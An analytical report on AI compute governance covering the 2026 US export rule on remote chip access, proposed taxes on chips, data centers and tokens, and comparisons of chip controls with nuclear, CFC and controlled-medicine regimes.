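BIS calculates a chip's TPP from its top speed, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the smallest number that exceeds the threshold is:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips**

The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them reach the threshold. The B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so 223 are enough. National Law Review calculated these figures because BIS did not say how many chips its threshold equals. The threshold is less than half the 26,900,000 TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy in a year without a license, though it applies to access rather than purchases.

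At 16 bits per number, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 758 of them can do about 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another. If they average 40% of their top speed, 90 days of training gives:

**7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

| Training compute | Time needed on 758 H100s at 40% of top speed |
|---|---|
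| 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 90 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act | about 13 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest runs probably passed in 2025 | about 10½ years |

A developer would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold, to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A company that stays below the limit at one provider therefore cannot rent nearly enough chips there to train a model on the scale of the largest ones.

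It leaves much more room for smaller models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, a model it released in December 2024. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with the H100's arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. Running around the clock, 758 chips would supply those hours in about five months. Developers usually need more compute for experiments and failed attempts, so the whole project would take longer. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

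The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, but not how much computing the customer does in total. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below it and can do about 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that rents 2,000 for a single day goes over it, although it does less than a hundredth as much computing. A limit on capacity is easier to apply because a data center can check it before the rental begins. To apply a limit on total use, the data center would have to keep a running count and stop customers who reached the limit.

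As chips improve, fewer are needed to reach a fixed threshold, so more ordinary rentals will require a license. But if developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute, a renter below the threshold can do more than before.

### Who falls outside the rule

The rule covers users based on their nationality and how much computing power they use. Data centers don't have to check their other customers for dangerous uses, so a French or Brazilian company can rent 10,000 chips without a license, whatever it plans to do with them. The rule also deliberately excludes small users. A criminal group running a downloaded model on eight chips is at about 1% of the threshold, so it isn't covered even if it is in a restricted country.

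Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether a data center operator must count the chips rented by separate restricted customers together. For example, if 200 Chinese start-ups each rent four H100s from the same data center, their combined 800 chips exceed the threshold. If operators must count them together, the simplest response may be to refuse all Chinese customers, as some banks have refused entire categories of merchant.

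The opposite problem arises when one customer uses several providers. Ten unrelated data centers could each rent 700 chips to the same Chinese company without exceeding the threshold, and none would necessarily know about the other nine. If the company connected the sites to train a single model, the sites might count as linked, but each operator would see only its own part. Training across distant sites is also harder because the chips have to exchange results over slower connections, but this matters much less for separate experiments or for running finished models.

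The rule also does not apply to data centers in the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. National Law Review points out that the rule's text does not cover a Chinese company that rents compute from an American facility. US authorities can still investigate these rentals, and more easily than they could at a data center in Thailand. But the rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and it does not stop them from renting in the market with the largest cloud providers.

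The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or content for users of online shops and social media. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system may do nothing else. This exception protects a common business use, but someone has to confirm how the chips are used. An operator can check the customer's stated purpose when it signs the contract, but making sure that the customer does not also train a language model on the same chips would take continuing supervision.

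### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the executive branch its main export control powers, which cover the movement of goods, software and technology. A company that rents out computing time sends the customer none of these, and BIS had advised that this service was not subject to its rules. Its officials had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended the law to remote use. WilmerHale notes that Congress has not passed the bill, which leaves doubt about whether BIS can impose every part of the November rule.

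In response, the government can argue that the new rule still regulates chips. The license requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip for a prohibited use, and US export rules have long restricted goods based on their end use. This argument is strongest for new sales and weaker for a chip that has been in the same data center for two years, since only its user changes.

BIS also claims that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" has always covered a data center if a restricted company is its "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning that the company uses more than 50% of the compute. BIS has urged companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier rentals contestable, and the National Law Review article mocks the idea that companies were under a prohibition for three years without noticing.

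The older control and the new one can lead to different results:

| H100s in the data center | H100s rented to one Chinese company | License under the new threshold | License under BIS's reading of the older control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | no | yes |
| 2,000 | 700 | no | no |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | yes | no |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | yes | yes |

The 50% test matters most for small data centers that investors built around a single Chinese customer. It also puts operators that relied on the earlier advice at risk, because applying for a license now may draw attention to what they did before. BIS needs information from these companies, but the threat of penalties for past conduct gives them a reason to withhold it.

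The government also drafted the rule in an unusual way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale read the announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government. Such disagreement does not make the rule unlawful, but BIS must interpret and enforce unclear provisions that it did not write.

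### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all the chips were as fast as an H100, the middle estimate would be about 185 times the rental threshold, and the low estimate about 13 times.

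Renting is harder to measure because the chips do not have to cross another border. Import figures show that large numbers of chips went to Southeast Asia, but they don't record who used them. Some chips served local customers, some served Chinese renters, and smugglers probably moved others on to China. National Law Review describes some diversion as likely but notes that operators had less reason to smuggle chips they could apparently rent to the same customers legally.

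This suggests that renting and smuggling are substitutes. If the November rule makes renting harder, some Chinese companies will pay more for smuggled chips, making diversion more profitable. The license requirement also makes smuggling harder, but only in the five countries it covers. Companies can also buy chips legally under the January 2026 conditions or use Chinese-made ones. If overseas rental fell, Chinese companies would therefore lose less computing power in total than they had stopped renting.

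### Cloud providers as the point of control

Two years before the rule, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments use compute providers as intermediaries. The providers would protect the systems they host, keep records for regulators, verify what large customers are doing, and enforce the rules by limiting or ending access.

Suppliers have more control over chips they rent out than over chips they sell. A buyer who lied about its plans can keep a chip for years, but a provider can end a rental within minutes. The provider also records how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because it bills on that basis. It can use these records to calculate the most compute a customer could have put into a training run, without looking at the customer's data.

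One disadvantage of relying on providers is that they, like chip sellers, have to infer what their customers are doing. Inspecting a large job closely enough to be sure of its purpose would expose trade secrets and private data. Customers who expect questions can divide their work among providers or buy their own chips. Strict providers can also lose business to lax ones, as in DNA synthesis.

The November rule uses only part of what Heim and colleagues proposed. It relies on providers to keep records and refuse service, but its main test is who owns the customer. Company registers and contracts can often show this, whereas no document reliably shows that a model will be safe. Ownership can still be hard to establish when a company uses intermediaries or changes its structure, and BIS included indirect control in the rule partly to deal with spinoffs.

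Chip sellers and data centers must now both check the same renters, which duplicates work but gives a regulator two sets of records to compare. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also advises companies that finance data centers to review their exposure. These lenders have their own reason to ask who a data center's customers are, because they could lose their money if BIS cuts off the data center's supply.

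Foreign operators could try to avoid these duties by using other chips. Mixing American chips with foreign parts will not help, because the rule removes the usual allowance for products with a small share of US content. BIS also kept its worldwide rule on advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology. An operator would need chips made without that technology, and few factories can make competitive ones. As long as that remains true, the US government can influence data centers abroad because they depend on future chip shipments.

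## Who would pay a tax on computing power

Everyone who uses computing power would pay a tax on it, whereas export licenses restrict certain customers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on chips, data centers and AI services among the options open to US lawmakers. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A government that wants revenue from them now would have to tax what they buy or sell.

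### Taxes on chips and data centers

Few firms would remit a chip tax, because few sell AI chips. The United States already has a limited version. On January 14, 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of advanced chips but exempted chips for US data centers. *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, argues for keeping the exemption.

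A chip tax doesn't cover chips that firms already own, and firms that expect the tax can stock up beforehand. An import duty also doesn't cover chips in foreign data centers, which American developers can rent over the internet. Google and Amazon can also reduce the tax because they design their own chips. Suppose such a chip costs $7,500 to make and would sell for $30,000. A 25% tax on the sale price would be $7,500, but the company never sells the chip. If the tax applies to the manufacturing cost instead, it would be only $1,875.

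Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee from 2027, wants to tax data centers. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a tax on their gross receipts at a low single-digit rate. The company that runs the data center and can sell its services would usually remit the tax. Wyden released a draft bill in October 2026, according to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that the draft leaves the rate open but sets a higher one for data centers used by hyperscalers, the largest data center companies. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a rate of 10%.

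A company that runs its own AI models in its own data center has no receipts from that computing. The committee staff would therefore tax the largest companies on at least a minimum amount, based on the data center's costs plus a profit markup. If a data center costs $1 billion a year and the markup is 20%, the company would pay tax on at least $1.2 billion. At a rate of 3%, it would owe at least $36 million.

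The minimum could apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets. It could also apply to any data center that provides over half its services to one customer, if that customer spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. A large customer might spread its work across sites so that it uses less than half of each one's services. It could also move the work abroad. The staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centers that serve Americans, though they have decided to tax data centers in space.

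Virginia taxes electricity instead. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes its tax as apparently the first in the country tied directly to data centers' electricity use. The rate is $11,000 per million kilowatt-hours. A provision quoted in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal* (Bacon's Rebellion) also applies the tax to power that a data center generates itself, so a company can't avoid it by owning its chips or power plant. A large cluster draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so a chip that runs all year would add about $120 in tax. Over five years that is $600, or 2% of the price of a $30,000 chip.

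### Token taxes and tradable permits

A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes, and AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose that these companies pay the government a percentage of what they bill for tokens. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens against its own records. If that failed, the government could charge for typical usage, and as a last resort auditors could examine how the model produces its answers. Irwin and colleagues accept that the first two methods still need research, so for now only the audits, the most intrusive method, would work.

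Their tax would exempt sales to other businesses. A bank that replaces call-center staff with a chatbot would owe nothing, although concern about displaced workers is a main reason for the tax. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that a token tax with this exemption is an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips would also escape the token tax, because it buys no tokens. AI companies that do sell tokens could under-report them or secretly answer with a cheaper model. When one company owns both the model and the data center, Irwin and colleagues would give it both sets of duties, but it would then be auditing itself.

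A permit system would require companies to hold tradable allowances for their computing, like those for ozone-depleting chemicals. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) base their proposal in *AI Cap-and-Trade* on carbon markets, which mostly give allowances away. One method, called grandfathering, gives each company allowances for a fraction of its past use. New AI developers would have no past use, so they would have to buy all their allowances, as new CFC producers did.

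The other method, benchmarking, sets a company's allowances by multiplying its output by an efficiency standard. Bornstein and Bedi's figures imply that a model with 500 billion weights uses about 10¹² FLOP per token. If the standard were 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a developer that used 6 × 10¹¹ could sell a third of its allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect academics and small companies to profit this way. But a company that doubled its output would receive twice as many allowances, so benchmarking rewards efficiency without limiting total computing. Companies could also earn extra allowances by making their models' answers longer.

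### A 25% levy on a $30,000 chip

How much of a tax customers pay depends heavily on the seller's profit margin. Suppose a single company makes a chip for $7,500 and sells it for $30,000. Its gross margin is 75%, the figure CCIA gives for Nvidia's 2025 financial year. These numbers are consistent with the straight-line demand curve P = 52,500 − q, where P is the price in dollars and q is the number of chips sold, so the company sells 22,500 chips.

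The government now takes 25% of revenue. The seller keeps 75 cents of each dollar, so it needs $10,000 of sales to cover the $7,500 cost of a chip. It therefore sets its price as if its cost had risen to $10,000:

**New price = (52,500 + 10,000) ÷ 2 = $31,250**

The price rises by about 4% and sales fall by about 6%. The levy is $7,812.50 per chip. Buyers pay $1,250 of it through the higher price, and the other $6,562.50 comes out of the seller's profit on each chip. The seller's total profit falls by a third.

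This result depends on several assumptions:

| Case | Buyer's price before | Buyer's price after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% levy on revenue, straight-line demand | $30,000 | $31,250 | 4% |
| Demand with the same elasticity at every price | $30,000 | $40,000 | 33% |
| Factories can make only 20,000 chips | $32,500 | $32,500 | 0% |
| Fixed levy of $7,812.50 per chip | $30,000 | $33,906 | 13% |
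| Renting the chip from a cloud company with its own markup | $41,250 | $41,875 | 1.5% |
| Large buyer that could make an equivalent chip for $30,500 | $30,000 | $30,500 | 1.7% |

If factory capacity limits output to 20,000 chips, buyers bid the price up to $32,500 even without a levy. The seller then bears the whole levy, as with a tax on top of a production cap, and buyers would pay more only if the rate rose above 40%.

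If the levy applies in only one country, sellers can pass more of it on to buyers there because they can sell elsewhere. A seller with limited stock that can get $30,000 for a chip abroad will want the same from an American buyer, who would then pay $37,500 including a 25% import duty. This makes CCIA's assumption that buyers would bear nearly all of a US chip tariff plausible, even though Nvidia's margin could absorb a lot of tax. But America is such a large market that diverting chips from it would lower prices abroad, so sellers would probably bear some of the tariff.

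A levy on performance would charge a fixed amount for each unit of TPP. At about 49 cents a unit, an H100 would owe $7,812.50, the same as in the first case, but its price would rise three times as much because a fixed levy, unlike a percentage levy, does not grow when the seller raises its price. The faster B200 would owe about $17,800. Sellers could reduce the tax by designing chips with lower rated speed and better memory, since TPP does not count memory.

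### When small developers pay more than large ones

Small developers usually rent chips. In the example with a cloud company, the renter pays $625 more over the chip's life, half the increase for someone who buys the chip directly, because the cloud company gives up some of its markup. If cloud companies keep charging 37.5% more than the chip costs them, the renter pays about $1,720 more. The example leaves out the costs of electricity and buildings.

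A large developer has more bargaining power if it can make its own chips. In the last row of the table, the seller cannot charge it more than $30,500 without losing the sale. Small developers cannot make their own chips and may pay the full $31,250, a price increase two and a half times as large. The gap is wider if the large developer already uses its own chips and the levy does not apply to those chips.

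A tax on data center receipts would put small developers at the same disadvantage if it applied to the computing they rent but not to what a large company does for itself. The minimum in the Wyden proposal is meant to prevent this. The staff would also exempt small local operators, unless they sell to a hyperscaler.

Companies that borrow to build data centers are also vulnerable. CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would add 15.6% to the cost of a US data center. It assumes that companies paying from their own cash flow would delay or relocate about 10% of their planned investment, and that companies dependent on borrowing would delay, relocate or cancel about 40%. CCIA has an interest in a high estimate, but a company that can barely cover its loan payments does have less room to absorb a cost than one with large profits.

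A thin profit margin has a similar effect. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* claims that the Wyden excise could push total taxes above 100% of data centers' profits in some places. At a 3% rate, an operator that makes a $5 profit on $100 of receipts would owe $3, or 60% of that profit, before any other tax. It would have to raise its prices or close. The seller in the chip example could pay the same 3% out of a gross profit of $75 on $100 of receipts.

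Higher computing costs may help some companies that build products on other companies' models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider that sells computing and AI models to two competing firms. When computing becomes cheaper, consumers and the provider gain, but the two firms may earn less. A tax that made computing more expensive could therefore leave such firms better off and their customers worse off, though the study modeled only three companies.

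### The US share of chip sales to China

The closest real example is the payment the US government asked for on chip sales to China. In April 2025, it banned sales of Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip. In July, it said it would allow them but did not issue the licenses. According to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump agreed on August 6 that the government would receive 15% of the revenue, and the Commerce Department approved the licenses two days later. AMD accepted the same terms. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

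The US Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. Neither the companies nor the government called the payment a tax, and presenting it as voluntary may have been an attempt to avoid the ban. The Tax Policy Center doubts that it was voluntary if the companies could not get licenses without paying.

In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25%. The import duty of January 2026 offers a different legal way to collect that money, because the government can charge the 25% when a chip made in Taiwan enters the United States on its way to China. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, but a company could still argue that this one is in effect an export tax.

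There is little public evidence on prices. The Tax Policy Center expected the 15% payment to make American chips more expensive in China but gave no price data. Under the costs and demand assumed in the chip example, a 15% share would raise the price by about 2%, and a 25% share by about 4%. But if the seller could sell the same chip elsewhere for $30,000 without paying a share, it would need to charge a Chinese buyer $40,000 to earn as much after paying a 25% share. The effect on price therefore depends mainly on whether chips are scarce.

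A Wall Street research firm estimated that the 15% share would raise about $2 billion, which implies sales of about $13 billion. The Tax Policy Center warned that the payment would encourage smuggling and push China to make its own chips, and that sellers could avoid it by selling to a middleman in another country. *Taxing AI to serve public good* (O'Neil, 2025) was more favorable, citing the payment as an example of how a tax on AI inputs could work. The payment may be simple to administer because the government can refuse a license to a company that does not pay. A tax on ordinary domestic sales would not have that advantage.

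### Whether to tax an input at all

Albrecht bases his case against a compute tax on a standard result in economics, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. A government that needs revenue should tax what people consume, not the goods firms use to make other goods. If it taxes computing, a drug company may use slower or more expensive methods to avoid the tax, and society gets fewer drugs from the same resources. A tax on final sales can raise the same money without affecting how the company does its research.

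Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, adds that the cost of an input tax builds up through the supply chain. The amount depends on how the tax is designed. A 5% tax on receipts at each of three stages can add nearly 16% to the cost of an input that passes through all three. A single tax on chips compounds only if firms add a markup to it. If they only pass on their costs, the tax shrinks as a share of the price at each stage. For example, if chips make up 40% of a cloud company's costs and cloud services make up 10% of a software company's costs, a 25% increase in chip prices adds 1% to the price of the software.

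A tax on computing power is most justified when computing causes harm that buyers do not pay for. The government could then tax each unit of computing according to the harm it causes. Faivre and Cen give the example of higher electricity and water bills near data centers. Utilities already measure how much electricity a data center uses, and a kilowatt-hour strains the local grid equally whatever the model is doing, so an electricity tax would match this harm almost as well as a carbon tax matches the harm from burning fuel.

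The tax matches harm from misuse much less closely. Suppose one chip in 10,000 contributes to $50 million of harm. A tax of $5,000 on every chip would equal the average harm, but it would charge the buyers of the other 9,999 chips for harm they did not cause. Albrecht also argues that computing may benefit people who do not pay for it, for example by helping others invent new products, in which case the right tax could be negative. He doubts that anyone can measure this benefit well enough to set a subsidy, and a tax based on average risk has the same measurement problem.

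Some of the organizations in this dispute have a financial interest in it. Member companies fund CCIA, and technology companies are among the supporters of ITIF, the think tank that published *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*. That paper argues that a compute tax would discourage small firms most and move investment abroad. But industry has also supported work in favor of AI taxes. The Tax Foundation notes that the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood proposed token taxes through a symposium that Anthropic organized. They want to tax final use, and Albrecht quotes their comparison of a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution."

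### Raising revenue or reducing risk

Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax's aims of raising money and reducing risk conflict, because the first works best if people keep buying the product and the second requires changing what they do. In the chip example, the 25% levy raises $166 million and reduces sales by only 6%. To halve sales, the government would have to take 75% of revenue. The most it could raise is about $375 million, at a rate of about two thirds.

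The 25% levy comes mostly out of profit and hardly changes use, which is an advantage for raising revenue. Gordon and Patel see the same advantage in a tax on windfall profits, but they doubt that any tax on AI alone would make much difference to the federal debt, and they would rather tax capital income more effectively. Korinek also expects a compute tax to raise little. The economist Simon Johnson supports one as a way to slow automation.

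A tax intended to slow the most capable models would need a high rate and would have to cover computing that companies do for themselves. It would also encourage developers to use less computing for the same result. Irwin and colleagues point out that if a model needs half as many FLOP to write the same code, the FLOP tax on it falls by half even though the model is just as useful. Bornstein and Bedi want this efficiency because it saves energy, but a regulator worried about what the models can do would see it as a way around the tax.

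Revenue can still reduce risk if the government spends it on oversight, as Faivre and Cen suggest, so a modest tax could be useful even if it changed nobody's behavior. But officials who rely on the money have a reason to keep sales going. The Tax Policy Center made a similar point about the China payments, which give the government a share of the proceeds from sales it had banned on security grounds a few months earlier.

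## How AI chips differ from uranium, medicines and other controlled inputs

A tax changes how much computing people buy, but a government worried about a particular use may also want to know where the chips are and who runs them. Governments already keep such accounts for nuclear material and addictive medicines, and supporters of chip tracking often cite both as precedents. The comparison depends on what kind of input a chip is:

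| | Uranium | CFCs | Drug precursors | Controlled medicines | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does use consume it? | Yes, over years in a reactor | It escapes, sometimes after decades | Yes, in one reaction | Yes, in one dose | No, a chip works for years |
| Can regulators tell lawful use apart? | Largely, by the level of enrichment | No need, since every release does harm | Partly, by customer and quantity | Partly, by prescription | Partly, by customer and scale |
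| Can someone rent it from a distance? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| How large is the existing stock? | Large, mostly held by governments and power companies | Large, in old foam and equipment | Small | Small, in pharmacies and homes | Large, mostly in data centers |
| Are there substitutes? | Plutonium, for weapons | Several, which regulators welcomed | Several, which weakened the controls | Other drugs and illegal supplies | Consumer chips, uncontrolled chips and more efficient training |

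### What each difference means for chips

Users of a consumable input have to keep buying it, so a regulator who cuts off the supply soon stops its use. The 1995 action against precursor suppliers worked this way. A ban on AI chip sales, however, would not stop people from using the chips already sold.

Suppose chips last five years and yearly sales have doubled each year, from 1 million to 2, 4, 8 and 16 million. Customers then own 31 million chips. If sales stop, only the oldest 1 million wear out in the next year. After three years, 24 million chips, or 77%, still work. If sales had been steady, only 40% would still work. In a fast-growing market, a ban on sales therefore prevents growth but reduces existing capacity only slowly.

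Chips are not used up when they run, but they could be designed to require a license that expires. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of independent circuits, called security blocks, in each processor to prevent its use without a valid license. The blocks check a digital signature to confirm that a license is genuine, and generate random numbers so that an owner cannot reuse an old one. Disabling one block would not unlock the chip, because the others would still work. If each license covered a fixed amount of computing, a regulator could ration use much as allowances ration CFC production. The design would not restrict chips that companies already own.

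US lawmakers have been wary of kill switches in AI chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act avoids language that suggests a mandatory kill switch, and would prohibit features that weaken a chip's security or disable the chip without due process.

It is easier to distinguish lawful from unlawful use with uranium than with AI chips, because uranium's enrichment level is evidence of its intended use. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons typically need about 90%. An inspector can measure this percentage in a sample. A chip has no comparable property, so an inspector has to find out who used it and how many other chips it was used with.

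People can rent AI chips remotely, so a chip and its user may be in different places. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report their location, which would help owners prove that they have not diverted them. This would help against smuggling but would not show who rents a chip, so the November 2026 export rule relies on customer records.

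The existing stock of AI chips is large, but much of it is hard to hide because it sits in data centers that use a lot of power. A typical AI data center has computing power equal to about 100,000 H100s, according to *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, it would draw about 125 megawatts. A regulator starting an inventory could find these sites quickly and would spend most of its effort on smaller ones.

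A government may be able to control foreign factories that make substitute chips through the factories' suppliers, as the United States does. It has much less control over other substitutes, such as consumer chips, which billions of people own, or a discovery that lets developers train the same model with less computing.

### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare the supply chains for uranium and AI chips. Mines produce uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or weapons material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and can lead to useful or harmful products.

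The parallel between chips and uranium is not exact, because a chip does not become part of the model. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data center is more like an enrichment plant. Data correspond to the uranium.

Advocates of AI chip controls mainly want to borrow the accounting system used for nuclear material. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency keep records of who produces nuclear material, where it goes, and how people use and dispose of it. They check the records with inspections, remote monitoring and serial numbers. A similar system for AI would track each advanced chip from the factory to its data center.

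Nuclear inspectors closely watch breakout time, the shortest time a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. An equivalent for AI would be the time a country or company needs to complete a training run of a given size. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 292 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 would take about 29 days. A regulator who knows how many chips someone has can therefore estimate how much warning an inspection system would give. If developers find a more efficient training method, the actual warning will be shorter than the estimate.

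Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because some steps in making them depend on a single company. Each of the goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips emit no radiation, so border officials cannot detect them as they can nuclear material. Copying is also a greater problem with AI, because someone who steals a weapon design still needs uranium, while someone who copies a trained model can use it without further training.

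Sastry and colleagues find the nuclear record encouraging because few countries have acquired nuclear weapons and there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years. But North Korea did build weapons, partly with the help of illegal supply networks. It is also unclear how much the controls achieved by themselves, since military alliances, cost and technical difficulty may have discouraged other countries. Governments built this patchwork of controls over decades, often in response to crises, whereas a system for chips may have to work sooner.

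### Can regulators leave ordinary users alone?

The main objection to the comparison is that uranium has few uses and chips have many. In large quantities, uranium is useful mainly for weapons and electricity. Electricity has countless uses, but the controls apply before it reaches users, so inspectors can watch the mines, enrichment plants and reactors without learning anything about the people who use it.

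A chip leaves the factory as a general-purpose product, so officials who want to know whether someone is using it dangerously have to look at its users. Critics of strict chip controls argue that no known technology can identify only the dangerous work while protecting everyone else's privacy. This does not rule out export controls or know-your-customer checks, but it means stricter controls intrude further and give more power to whoever runs them.

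Monitoring by size avoids part of this problem. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, and a rule applies to customers who use more than 10,000 together. The rule would apply to a single customer renting all the chips, but not to any of 100 customers renting 1,000 each. The operator can use its billing records to distinguish the two cases. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe does not appear in those records, because the AI company rents the chips. The chatbot is like electricity, a general-purpose product made after the point where the control applies.

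The number of chips a company has does not show what it uses them for. An AI company with 50,000 chips may be training a new model or answering questions with an old one. The way the chips are connected may indicate which, since training depends on fast connections much more than answering questions does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes hardware that could check how a cluster is set up and, if regulators authorized it, limit how many chips connect. The limit would not require reading customers' data, but it would become less reliable if developers learned to train well over slower connections.

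Sastry and colleagues suggest another way to protect privacy, based on the "information barriers" developed for nuclear inspections. These let an inspector confirm that a warhead complies with an agreement without revealing the warhead's design. A similar system for AI might report only whether a computation followed the rules, perhaps as a single yes or no. It would need to be secure against both a company that wants to cheat and a government that wants to see more.

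Regulators cannot use the size of a computing job to identify harm that comes from small jobs or ordinary users. Nobody can turn electricity from a nuclear plant back into weapons material, but a user can put a model's answer to harmful use, and counting chips will not reveal it. The objection is therefore weak against a limit on the largest training runs but strong against using chip controls to prevent misuse. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls. Regulators who follow that advice spare most users from the controls but give up control over anything dangerous that people can do with a few chips.

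### Plan A's chip rules

The argument became more concrete in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A in *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, and they delay it until 2040. In their announcement of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likened the plan's picture of international cooperation to a fairy tale.

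The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, summarizes the plan's rules for chips:

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Companies that buy the chips do the same, and need permission to resell them.
- Data centers register, accept inspections and protect themselves against cyberattack.
- Data centers that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and let others verify that they are running the code they claim to run.
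- The chips eventually contain software that lets either the United States or China halt their work. Cruder switches serve until the technology is ready.

Neither country would have to trust the other, because each could inspect the other's data centers. New chips are easier to control than existing ones because few companies design or make them, even counting Chinese companies such as Huawei. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that officials would find existing chips by looking for large data centers and using sales records to trace chips to smaller sites. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips, which officials would then move to licensed sites.

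The other 1.5% could still be a lot of computing. If a country had chips equal to 5 million H100s, it could hide the equivalent of 75,000, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project with 1.5% of a country's computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate depends on forecasts of how fast AI can improve itself, which are much less certain than a count of chips.

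A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan describes how governments would watch each other but not how they would decide what to prohibit. In the scenario, the two presidents settle a dispute over a new training method by bargaining and threatening each other. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, put numerical limits and a formula for consumption in the treaty itself. Kokotajlo replied that critics were welcome to propose a better decision procedure, and that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none.

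### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander answers people who call Plan A a surveillance state by comparing it to the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies must also guard against theft. These rules have not made the medicines very expensive. He puts the price of a 30-day supply of Xanax at $14. He expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because there are fewer factories, and larger companies own them.

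He guesses that the rules would add a few percent to the price of chips. He also estimates that the price of a given amount of computing falls about 30% a year, so a 3% increase would be offset in about a month. But his guess covers only the cost of registration and inspections, and the scenario also caps how fast the production of computing power can grow in the 2030s. If buyers wanted more than the cap allowed, prices could rise much further, as they did for CFCs.

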